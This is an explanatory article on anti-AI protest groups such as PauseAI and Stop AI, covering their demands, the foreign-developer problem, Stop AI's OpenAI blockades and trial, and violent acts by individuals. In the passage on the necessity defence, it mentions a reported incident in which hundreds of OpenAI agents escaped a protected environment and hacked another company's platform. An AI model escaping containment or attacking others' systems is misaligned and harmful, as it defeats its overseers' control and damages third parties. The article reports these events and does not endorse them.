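# Public protest against AI development and its reach across national borders

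## The groups, their demands and the problem of foreign developers

Protesters against AI development want AI companies to slow down, pause or permanently stop building more powerful systems. Since 2023 they have marched, picketed, fasted and blocked doors, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Many of them fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Others object to job losses, copied artwork or the water that data centres use. Most of the companies they target are American, but some leading developers are in China, and critics ask whether the protests can restrain companies outside the countries where they take place.

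A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but no longer is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. People disagree about where that line falls, and some think companies have reached it. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs.

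### From an open letter to a picket line

The protesters took their central demand from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. The Institute published the letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, and called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Researchers would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

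The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several NGOs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). In the same document, the Institute proposed using the total amount of computation in a training run to judge beforehand whether a model would be "more powerful than GPT-4". Computation is a rough proxy for a model's ability, and later campaigns also used it.

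No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Institute, told the Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop them.

By then a few people were making the demand in public protests. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023), published by Politico, reported that on 23 May 2023 five members of a new group, PauseAI, stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, one with a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, had founded the group that month in Utrecht. PauseAI's *About Us* describes the Brussels protest as the group's first public action, although PauseAI also lists protests at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

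The press release for the Brussels protest already raised most of the points in the later debate. PauseAI (2023) targeted Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but addressed its demand to governments, and to the European Union in particular. It argued that companies would not voluntarily give up their competitive positions, so governments had to impose a pause. Each country also had reasons not to go first, which would make a national pause hard to get, so PauseAI asked for an international summit.

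### Who wants what

PauseAI has since grown into an international campaign with national groups in many countries. It wants developers to stop training more powerful frontier models until they can meet stated safety conditions. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. It would refuse any general system beyond GPT-4's level unless the developer could guarantee its safety. A model would exceed that level if it had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or was expected to surpass GPT-4's abilities. Companies passed that level long ago, so the proposal, read literally, would now bar the training of any new frontier model that lacks such a guarantee.

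Stop AI, a group in Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban on building AGI or superintelligence. It campaigns through civil disobedience, in which protesters break the law openly and nonviolently and accept arrest. It also asks governments to destroy existing general-purpose models at or above GPT-4's level and to disband the companies that exist only to make them. Eventually, it would cap the training of any neural network at 10^12 operations, which an ordinary laptop performs in seconds. The cap is ten trillion times lower than PauseAI's threshold and would cover much everyday software as well as chatbots. Stop AI justifies the figure by comparing it with IBM's Watson computer, but its number for Watson is operations per second, while the cap is a total.

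Politicians and public figures have used the word "ban" for narrower proposals. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, and that he renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI development. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) also described the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 statement as a call for a ban, but its structure is closer to a pause, because the ban would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it.

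Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, has focused on the heads of companies. Its single demand, which Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes from the group's website, is that each of them publicly commit to pausing if the other leading developers credibly do the same. In its invitation to a 2026 march, the group addressed this demand by name to the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

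Pull the Plug started in Britain in late 2025. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, they want citizens' assemblies in which members of the public deliberate and make legally binding decisions about how AI should develop. The group's call for a London march, *March Against The Machines*, makes the more modest request that the UK government fund such assemblies. It focuses on the creativity, security and connection it says people are already losing.

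| Group | Main demand | Addressed to | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause under an international agency | Governments | The whole world |
| Stop AI | A ban, and destruction of existing general-purpose models | Governments | The United States first, then China and Russia |
| Stop the AI Race | A conditional pause; later also a US–China treaty | Company heads; later Presidents Trump and Xi | All leading developers |
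| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies and action on present harms | The UK government | The United Kingdom |

Campaigners against AI have often split into a safety camp, which fears catastrophe, and an ethics camp, which objects to harms people already suffer. PauseAI and Pull the Plug come from different camps but marched together in London in February 2026. Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points and that nobody had to choose between them. The difference matters more when it comes to borders, because the UK government can act on many present harms within its own territory, but a pause in AI development can prevent extinction only if it holds everywhere.

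### The argument about control

The safety camp fears that people will lose control of AI. Developers train frontier models on vast amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody understands the results well enough to predict or reliably control them. The Future of Life Institute made this a premise of its letter. If a company built a system more capable than its makers, with aims that differed from theirs, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and they might not get a second attempt. Stop AI argues that no experiment could prove that an AGI will never want something that leads to human extinction, and points out that humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct. Anthony Bailey, a protester whom Gordon (2024) interviewed in London for *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, argued that the systems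 people could most easily lose control of are also very profitable, so companies will build them unless something dissuades them. The protesters therefore conclude that development has to halt before such a system exists.

Researchers disagree about this. Gordon reported that, of the three scientists often called the godfathers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio accept that the technology could lead to human extinction, while Yann LeCun firmly disagrees. According to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, LeCun compared this concern to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. The comparison works only if dangerous AI is still far off, and it is less convincing now that the president of a leading developer thinks a product already on sale may be AGI.

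Another objection, from critics of the companies, has held up better. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that talk of existential risk is inflated and treats many different technologies as one autonomous agent. In their view, such talk also advertises the companies' products, since a product that might destroy civilisation must be very powerful, and it draws attention away from concrete harms and the people responsible for them. Much of this argument concerns who gains from the warning, and a warning can be correct even if companies profit from it. But Luccioni and LaCroix do identify a real problem for protesters, whose warnings may strengthen the companies' own account of what they are building.

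### Why borders matter

A foreign developer is an AI developer based outside the country where the protesters act. Protesters put pressure on a company mainly through people near it, namely employees who walk past the picket, customers, local reporters, and legislators who can regulate it. A developer on another continent may have none of these within the protesters' reach, so it can carry on even if they win at home. In an AFP report carried in Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who was at a San Francisco demonstration in November 2026, said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

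A country that stops AI development alone gives up an economic and military advantage, which is what worries its government. It may also fail to remove the danger, since an uncontrollable system would be no safer if it were built abroad. The second problem is harder for protesters to answer, because removing that danger is their reason for wanting to stop.

The problem of foreign developers grows with the length of the pause. Suppose all the companies in the protesters' country are nine months ahead of a foreign rival and all stop work. If they stop for six months, the world's most capable model arrives six months later. If they stop for five years, it arrives only nine months later, because the rival catches up and keeps going. A pause in one country therefore delays the frontier by at most that country's lead. This assumes that the rival's pace stays the same, which is doubtful. A rival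 that learns from the leaders' publications and products would lose a source of ideas, which could slow it down, but it might also gain their customers and staff, which could speed it up.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute responded to the objection that a pause would let other countries catch up. It said that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would "win" by building systems they could not control. The first argument does not apply to an open-ended pause. PauseAI concedes that no country or company will hold back for long if others do not, but it still urges individual countries to act at once, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are based. Stop AI thinks that protesters have to win in the United States first because the leading companies are there, and that this order solves part of the problem.

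Which developers count as foreign also depends on where the protesters are. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so British protesters there face both a local employer and a foreign owner. On the joint march of February 2026, they also passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The five people in Brussels protested outside an American company that had funded an American laboratory. The United States is the only country where protesters' own government has authority over most of the leading developers, and American protesters hear about China more often than protesters elsewhere.

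### Four routes to a developer abroad

The simplest way to reach a foreign developer is to protest at its offices in other countries. Staff there can pass the message to headquarters, and the host government can set conditions on what the company sells, which is why a picket of Microsoft in Brussels could sensibly address the European Union. This approach fails with a developer that has no local office and little local business.

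A movement in the developer's home country would put direct pressure on decision-makers, but outsiders cannot create one at will. Stop AI plans to draw 3.5% of the US population, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest and then help people in China and Russia resist their own governments. The 3.5% threshold comes from research on campaigns to overthrow tyrannical governments, which is a different task from stopping an industry. The San Francisco march of July 2026, held under another group's name, drew about 400 people, by Financial Express' count. Stop AI writes of its "faith" that people in China and Russia will want the same thing, and says it is still looking for contacts there. A Chinese movement would also depend on how much room citizens have to organize one.

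A company can make a conditional pledge to pause if its rivals do, even without protests abroad. Such a pledge is easy to make because it restrains nobody until the rivals join. A foreign developer still has to make a matching pledge that others can check.

The last route is a treaty between governments, each of which would then bind its own companies. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that Clémence Peyrot, who directs the French group Pause IA, told AFP in November 2026 that only an agreement between states could stop the race and that companies could not be trusted to guarantee public safety. PauseAI proposes to detect cheating by tracking advanced chips, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers, and it considers this feasible because so few firms make the chips. PauseAI UK would also let any sufficiently large group of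 countries veto the release of any superhuman system. With a treaty, protesters have to persuade only their own government, which must then persuade the others.

Scholars of international politics have studied a similar problem for decades. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described transnational advocacy networks of activists, charities, journalists and officials in several countries who share values and exchange information. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises their best-known idea, the "boomerang". When a government blocks a change that local activists want, the activists appeal to international organisations, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on that government. Marsal Baraldi (2023) recalls in *Beyond the Boomerang* that this pattern matched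 the experience of human rights campaigners and that the idea was well received in Latin America, especially Argentina.

AI protest against a Chinese developer fits this account badly, because the boomerang starts with people inside the country asking for help, and here the request comes from outside. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes a reverse pattern that fits better, in which international organisations that cannot change a policy at the international level start a campaign through local partners. Stop AI's search for contacts in China and Russia looks like an early attempt at this. Partners in China would be at risk, because Beijing could treat their demand that Chinese companies stop as coming from the country whose companies would benefit.

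The original version of the theory fits American developers better. Activists whom Washington ignores could ask allies in Europe to press for rules on what American companies may sell there, since those companies have European offices and customers to protect. The theory therefore suggests that protest is most promising where protesters already have a foothold, and much less promising as a way to reach developers in China.

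## Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI and the criminal trial

Protesters against OpenAI have a foothold that those against Chinese developers lack, and Stop AI has tested how much pressure it lets them apply. The group formed in 2024 in Oakland, across the bay from OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, moved from Seattle to start it, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Co-founder Guido Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join. Wynd Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years. Most of the other members had once shared a house in West Oakland.

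Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts that people worried about AI safety had until then mostly worked behind the scenes, in jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks. Stop AI recruited openly. It held weekly meetings in bars in San Francisco and Berkeley, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*.

### Four blockades

On 12 September 2024, members of Stop AI blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street. On 24 September and 21 October, they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, on Florida Street. Stop AI gave these dates in a public invitation to the trial of Kirchner and Reichstadter, then scheduled for 6 January 2025. It also announced their defence, that they had to act because OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. Five people signed up for the event. Nearly a year later,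 the two men were still awaiting trial.

The blockade that led to a jury trial took place on 22 February 2025, and a KQED reporter watched it. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors. Reichstadter said people had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it, then sat down in front of it with Kaufmyn and several others.

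OpenAI called 911. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the prosecution's account of what followed. Officers told the protesters they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

The trial concerned the February blockade, which took place on a Saturday when OpenAI's offices were closed. It was therefore less likely to keep anyone from work than the three blockades in 2024, which all fell on weekdays. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reported that three members had chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going in. That doesn't match what KQED's reporter saw in February, but Levy dated the action to 2024 and may have meant an earlier blockade.

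A judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. After announcing his plan on X, he went back on 4 December 2025, the day before his trial was due to start, and police arrested him again. The county jail held him without bond.

### The subpoena

In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify at the trial while Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr.

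The defendants wanted Altman to testify about the danger of AI. Reichstadter told KQED that Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Kaufmyn liked to cite Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". If the head of the company had said this under oath, the defence would hardly have needed to prove that the defendants' fear was reasonable.

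Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it when her trial opened.

The trial date moved from 21 November to 5 December, then to 29 January, and then to June 2026. Evangelista issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he missed the November hearing, and Kirchner disappeared soon afterwards. Kaufmyn stood trial alone, the first member of Stop AI to be tried in San Francisco.

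### The necessity defence

The defendants did not deny blocking the doors. They relied on necessity, a defence that excuses people who break the law to prevent a greater harm, such as someone who steals food to avoid starving. California's courts have developed it without any statute that defines it. Under the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), a defendant has to prove that each of these things is more likely true than not:

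- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
- she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
- a reasonable person would have believed so too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

A judge may refuse to let the jury consider a necessity defence if the activists lack substantial evidence for any one of its six requirements.

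Less than six weeks before the verdict on Kaufmyn, an appeal court whose rulings bind San Francisco's trial judges made the necessity defense harder to use. A jury had convicted Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights network Direct Action Everywhere, over two protests in which activists entered poultry farms and took birds they believed were suffering. In *People v. Hsiung* (2026), reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the court held that he could not use the defense, and most of its reasons apply to Stop AI.

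Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. When defendants plead necessity, courts look for a more immediate emergency, such as that of a prisoner who escapes because other inmates are about to attack her. In Hsiung's case, the judges cited the months of preparation, the legal advice and the training, and concluded that people who plan this carefully are not responding to an unforeseen emergency. Stop AI blocked the same company four times in under six months, and it had published its intention to plead necessity before the February blockade.

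The activists can fairly reply that, if they are right about superintelligence, the danger may come without any last-minute warning, so a rule that requires people to wait until the last minute can never cover it. This is a good argument to make to legislators, but a trial judge has to apply the existing rule.

The defendants would have to show that they had no lawful alternative, but the police had offered them one on the spot, which was to picket on the pavement a few feet away. They could answer that such a picket stops nothing, and that the open letter of 2023 had already failed to bring about a pause. Courts sometimes accept that earlier complaints were futile. But in the closest precedent, *In re Weller* (1985), people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant lost because they could not show that they lacked an adequate alternative. Hsiung had complained to the authorities many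 times, but the judges still doubted that he had run out of legal options, because he had never filed the sworn complaint that California law provides for animal cruelty.

Others have since tried a lawful route. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same county's court to try to freeze the development of frontier models, as Nagle (2026) reported in *Just the Docs*. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. Kaufmyn could not have brought that case in February 2025. The suit weakens the claim that the courts offer no way to stop the companies, but it does not show that they offered one when she sat down in front of the door.

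*A reasonable belief that the act would prevent the harm* combines the belief that AI may well kill everyone with the belief that blocking the door would help to prevent it. Many experts share the first belief, but the second is much harder to defend. Chaining an empty office shut does not interrupt the training of a model, and even if OpenAI had closed for good, its competitors would have carried on, as Stop AI's own demand for an international ban implies.

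The defendants could argue that the blockade would work indirectly, by drawing attention to the danger until governments acted. But it would then prevent the harm only by persuading people, as lawful protest does. The more the defendants rely on publicity, the harder it is for them to show that they had no lawful alternative.

The defendants had a stronger case on proportion. They hurt nobody, they locked an office that was already closed, and they feared the deaths of everyone on Earth. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins disagreed, saying the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office's account doesn't mention anyone being trapped or injured by the chain, though a chained exit is dangerous in a fire, and a closed office can still have guards or cleaners inside. Almost any reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh a few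 hours of that danger. But this helps the defendants only if the blockade reduced the risk of extinction at all, which was the weak point of their case.

The appeal court reversed Hsiung's convictions for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, because the trial judge had kept the jury from hearing evidence that he honestly but wrongly believed necessity made his conduct lawful. Both crimes require a specific intent, and a defendant who is honestly mistaken about the law may not have it. Kaufmyn faced the same trespass charge, and the ruling may matter even more to Reichstadter if he comes to trial, since he claimed a right of necessity aloud just before he locked the chain.

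His belief would have to be in good faith. Hsiung had written opinions from a law professor and a former federal prosecutor, but these may not be enough, since Simpson (2026) argues in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that a "result-oriented" opinion from a sympathetic lawyer would count against good faith. The argument also doesn't help with simpler charges such as refusing to leave, for which the court upheld Hsiung's conviction.

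### What the jury heard

Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty. As the trial opened, her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, was preparing to ask the judge to allow a necessity defence. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last about ten days if the judge agreed.

The jury did hear about the dangers of AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted about its 2023 letter, testified for the defence that companies should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees before they develop more capable systems, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Russell also testified that spring in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI in Oakland, but the judge there warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the technology's dangers, ABC News reported.

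International Business Times UK also reported that Kaufmyn argued necessity and that the jury rejected the argument. It is unclear whether the judge instructed jurors on necessity. If he did, they found that she had failed to prove at least one of the six elements, possibly the emergency or the lack of an alternative. Otherwise, they had no legal ground to acquit her for necessity, even if they believed all of Russell's testimony.

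Stop AI had said that the trial would be the first time a jury of "normal people" was asked about the threat of extinction. The jurors' task was narrower, and their verdict does not show what they thought of the threat. Kaufmyn still took it as their answer, saying that she was surprised to lose after Russell's testimony and that the verdict "made me disappointed in humans".

### The verdict and the sentence

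The San Francisco District Attorney announced the conviction on 9 June 2026. The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The word "riot" is part of the offence's name; the protesters were sitting in front of a door. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first count, leaving three. Mishaan told reporters that the dismissal was "because of first amendment issues".

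She faced up to a year in jail. Begert's court sentenced her to fourteen days, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but news reports of the sentence and the jailing mention no appeal against the conviction.

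Kaufmyn, by then 69, began a seven-day jail sentence on 14 August. International Business Times UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* noted that people had described hers as the first jail sentence linked to an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had been jailed earlier, but only while awaiting trial. A human rights group's statement, *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026), condemned her imprisonment and warned against disproportionate punishment. Her sentence was shorter than both the possible year and the thirty days she had predicted.

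The other two cases remain open, as far as news reports show. Reichstadter was out of jail by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened, and he spoke beside her on the steps of City Hall. No report gives a verdict or a new trial date for him, and Kirchner is still missing.

### A blockade as persuasion

Activists who block a door and accept arrest expect the blockade to disrupt the company and lead to arrests, the arrests to attract reporters, and the trial to give their argument a public hearing. Reichstadter thought this had worked. He told KQED that the blockades had drawn attention around the world and were the reason Altman had received a subpoena.

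Stop AI's blockades caused little disruption. The group never shut OpenAI for long, and on the day at issue in the trial there was almost no business to interrupt. Getting arrested was easier, because the protesters only had to stay where they were, but the verdict came nearly sixteen months after the doors were chained. In that time the group lost one of its three defendants. The judge who sentenced Kaufmyn made it a further offence for her to return to the protest site.

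The events that drew publicity had little to do with Stop AI's argument. The subpoena made national headlines because of where Altman was when he received it. When the trial opened, about twenty members of Stop AI gathered outside City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn partly blamed the short notice, since the court had told her only the previous Thursday to appear. Two months later, her week in jail got far more coverage than Russell's testimony had. David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, suggested that people might one day call Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", and newspapers repeated the phrase.

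Other events that August make it hard to tell how much of this attention Kaufmyn earned. Senator Sanders had just urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, and more than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies had signed a warning about AI that people could no longer understand or control. Kaufmyn said she was beginning to feel vindicated. She may have been right that opinion was changing, but politicians and researchers had their own reasons to speak out.

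Some activists have used similar tactics since, though not always for the same cause. Khan reported that more than thirty students occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office, and that police arrested thirteen of them. The students were protesting about jobs, water use and the political influence of technology companies. People who fear extinction remain limited in their willingness to take such risks. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Kaufmyn had made the same point in 2025, when she asked reporters to imagine sharing her beliefs and say what they would do.

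Better publicity would not have solved the plan's deeper problem. Stop AI demanded an international ban, which only governments could grant, but blocked the door of one company in its own city. A blockade of OpenAI can influence governments only if voters or officials take up the cause.

Kaufmyn seems to have drawn part of this conclusion herself. Even before the court ordered her to stay away from OpenAI, the group had begun protesting at City Hall because, she told Gazetteer SF, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hopes to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knows personally. The supervisors can pass laws, but any ban they passed would apply only within the city.

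## Violence by individuals and its effect on the peaceful groups

Sam Kirchner missed Kaufmyn's trial because he had vanished the previous November, after telling Stop AI's leader that nonviolence was not working. In April 2026 police arrested a man with no role in either Stop AI or PauseAI over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. Nobody was hurt, and there are no reports that Kirchner attacked OpenAI. But critics of the protesters concluded from both cases that people who keep hearing that AI is about to kill everyone will eventually use force to stop it.

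### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

According to To Vima's *Η περίεργη εξαφάνιση του Σαμ Κίρχνερ, ακτιβιστή κατά της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2025), Sam Kirchner, 27, argued with other members of Stop AI at a meeting on 15 November 2025 about the wording of messages for a coming protest. He left, saying he would carry out his own idea alone. That night he asked Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, for access to its money. Hall says he refused and Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. A few days later Kirchner was apologetic, but he told Hall that the movement's slow progress had exhausted him and that he no longer believed in nonviolence.

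Stop AI expelled him and at first kept the matter private. Then he missed a court hearing over the February blockade, and members who went to his flat in West Oakland found it unlocked and empty. They told the police and several AI companies that he was missing and might be dangerous. Callers also told the police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, and two people who said they knew him reported that he had talked about buying powerful weapons. On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* quotes, from Wired, a message warning staff that a Stop AI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees".

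No attack took place, but Hall spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys for Kirchner, afraid that he would hurt himself or others, according to a summary of SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Members also blamed the loss of the Altman subpoena on his absence from court. He was still missing in July 2026. That month, Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, reported that he had told a friend at their last meeting that it was too late for nonviolence.

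Almost everything known about Kirchner's intentions comes from former colleagues and unnamed callers, and nobody has heard his side. But the colleagues had little to gain from the story. Their warning led to a lockdown that linked their own group to a murder threat two weeks before its trial was due to start.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Altman was at home but unhurt (Tech Digest, *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman*, 2026). Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston area, at OpenAI's headquarters. In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Alexis Villalobos alleged under oath that Moreno-Gama had attacked the home, tried to break into the headquarters and told guards he would burn the building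 down and kill anyone inside.

Moreno-Gama was carrying a document under his name. The first part, "Your Last Warning", stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, mentioned advocating that others kill too, and listed executives and investors at other AI companies. The second part discussed "our impending extinction".

The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home faces eight state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, and two federal charges over the device and the damage. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said the suspect was acutely psychotic at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense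 Says* (2026).

Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that at a bail hearing in May, the defence said the suspect had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and the prosecution said he had planned the attack for weeks. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public. In July the court heard that his diagnosis qualified him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward told reporters afterwards that the defence was not seeking it for now. The judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

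The lawyers' accounts are less opposed than they sound. A psychotic person can plan for weeks, and can choose a target for political reasons.

Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot from a car near the same house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reported that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm. These arrests are weak evidence of a second attack on Altman.

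### What linked the suspect to the groups

Moreno-Gama had posted in the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI said he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord two years earlier and had written 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence. One from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This could be a threat or an ordinary call to join a march.

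Several months before the attack, he introduced himself on Stop AI's forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says it answered with a firm yes and that he never posted again.

Most of this evidence comes from the groups themselves, which have an obvious interest in it. The FBI's statement mentions neither group, but it includes only the facts that Villalobos thought necessary to justify an arrest. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June San Francisco police were still trying to identify a young woman who might have helped the suspect, but did not connect her to any organisation. The public record shows that the suspect used both forums, but contains no sign that either group encouraged or directed him.

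PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity, even if it is peaceful. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had "kicked out" Kirchner and Reichstadter because they wanted to use civil disobedience. She also said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages, and that Moreno-Gama never held an official role. Stop AI accepts lawbreaking but forbids violence. After the attack, it announced that it had removed both of its founders in 2025, although Reichstadter still spoke beside Kaufmyn when her trial opened.

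These rules protect a group's reputation better than they protect the public. When Elmore expelled two people who wanted to break the law, they founded a group that would. Kirchner was on his own after Stop AI expelled him. The group could warn the police because members knew him, knew where he lived and noticed that he was gone. Moreno-Gama was known only through a forum. When he asked about violence, the answer he got kept the subject off the forum but also ended the group's contact with him. His question looks alarming now, but moderators get many questions about what they allow, and few of the people who ask go on to attack anyone.

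### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, among those who keep insisting that extinction is imminent. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made a similar case after Kirchner disappeared. Altman called anxiety about AI "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

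One version of the argument applies a principle that most people accept, that it is permissible to use force against someone who is about to commit mass murder. If the head of an AI company is about to kill everyone, the principle seems to permit force against him. Kirchner came close to this argument in a Stop AI press release quoted by Techdirt, when he called letting OpenAI build superintelligence "equivalent to allowing the murder [of] people I love".

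The belief that extinction is close doesn't justify violence unless violence would also help prevent it. If someone killed Altman, OpenAI would appoint a successor, its competitors would carry on, and politicians would probably be warier of anyone who shared the killer's views. The same problem, whether the action would work, weakened Stop AI's necessity defence. So a person can consistently believe that extinction is close and that violence would be useless as well as wrong.

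Weiss-Blatt's claim, however, is about psychology. A frightened person may never ask whether violence would work. Campaigners often reply that a sincere warning is not incitement, and they are legally right, since American courts treat speech as incitement only if the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. But a warning that is not incitement can still make an attack more likely. Weiss-Blatt does not accuse campaigners of incitement, and she says plainly that Elmore never advocates violence.

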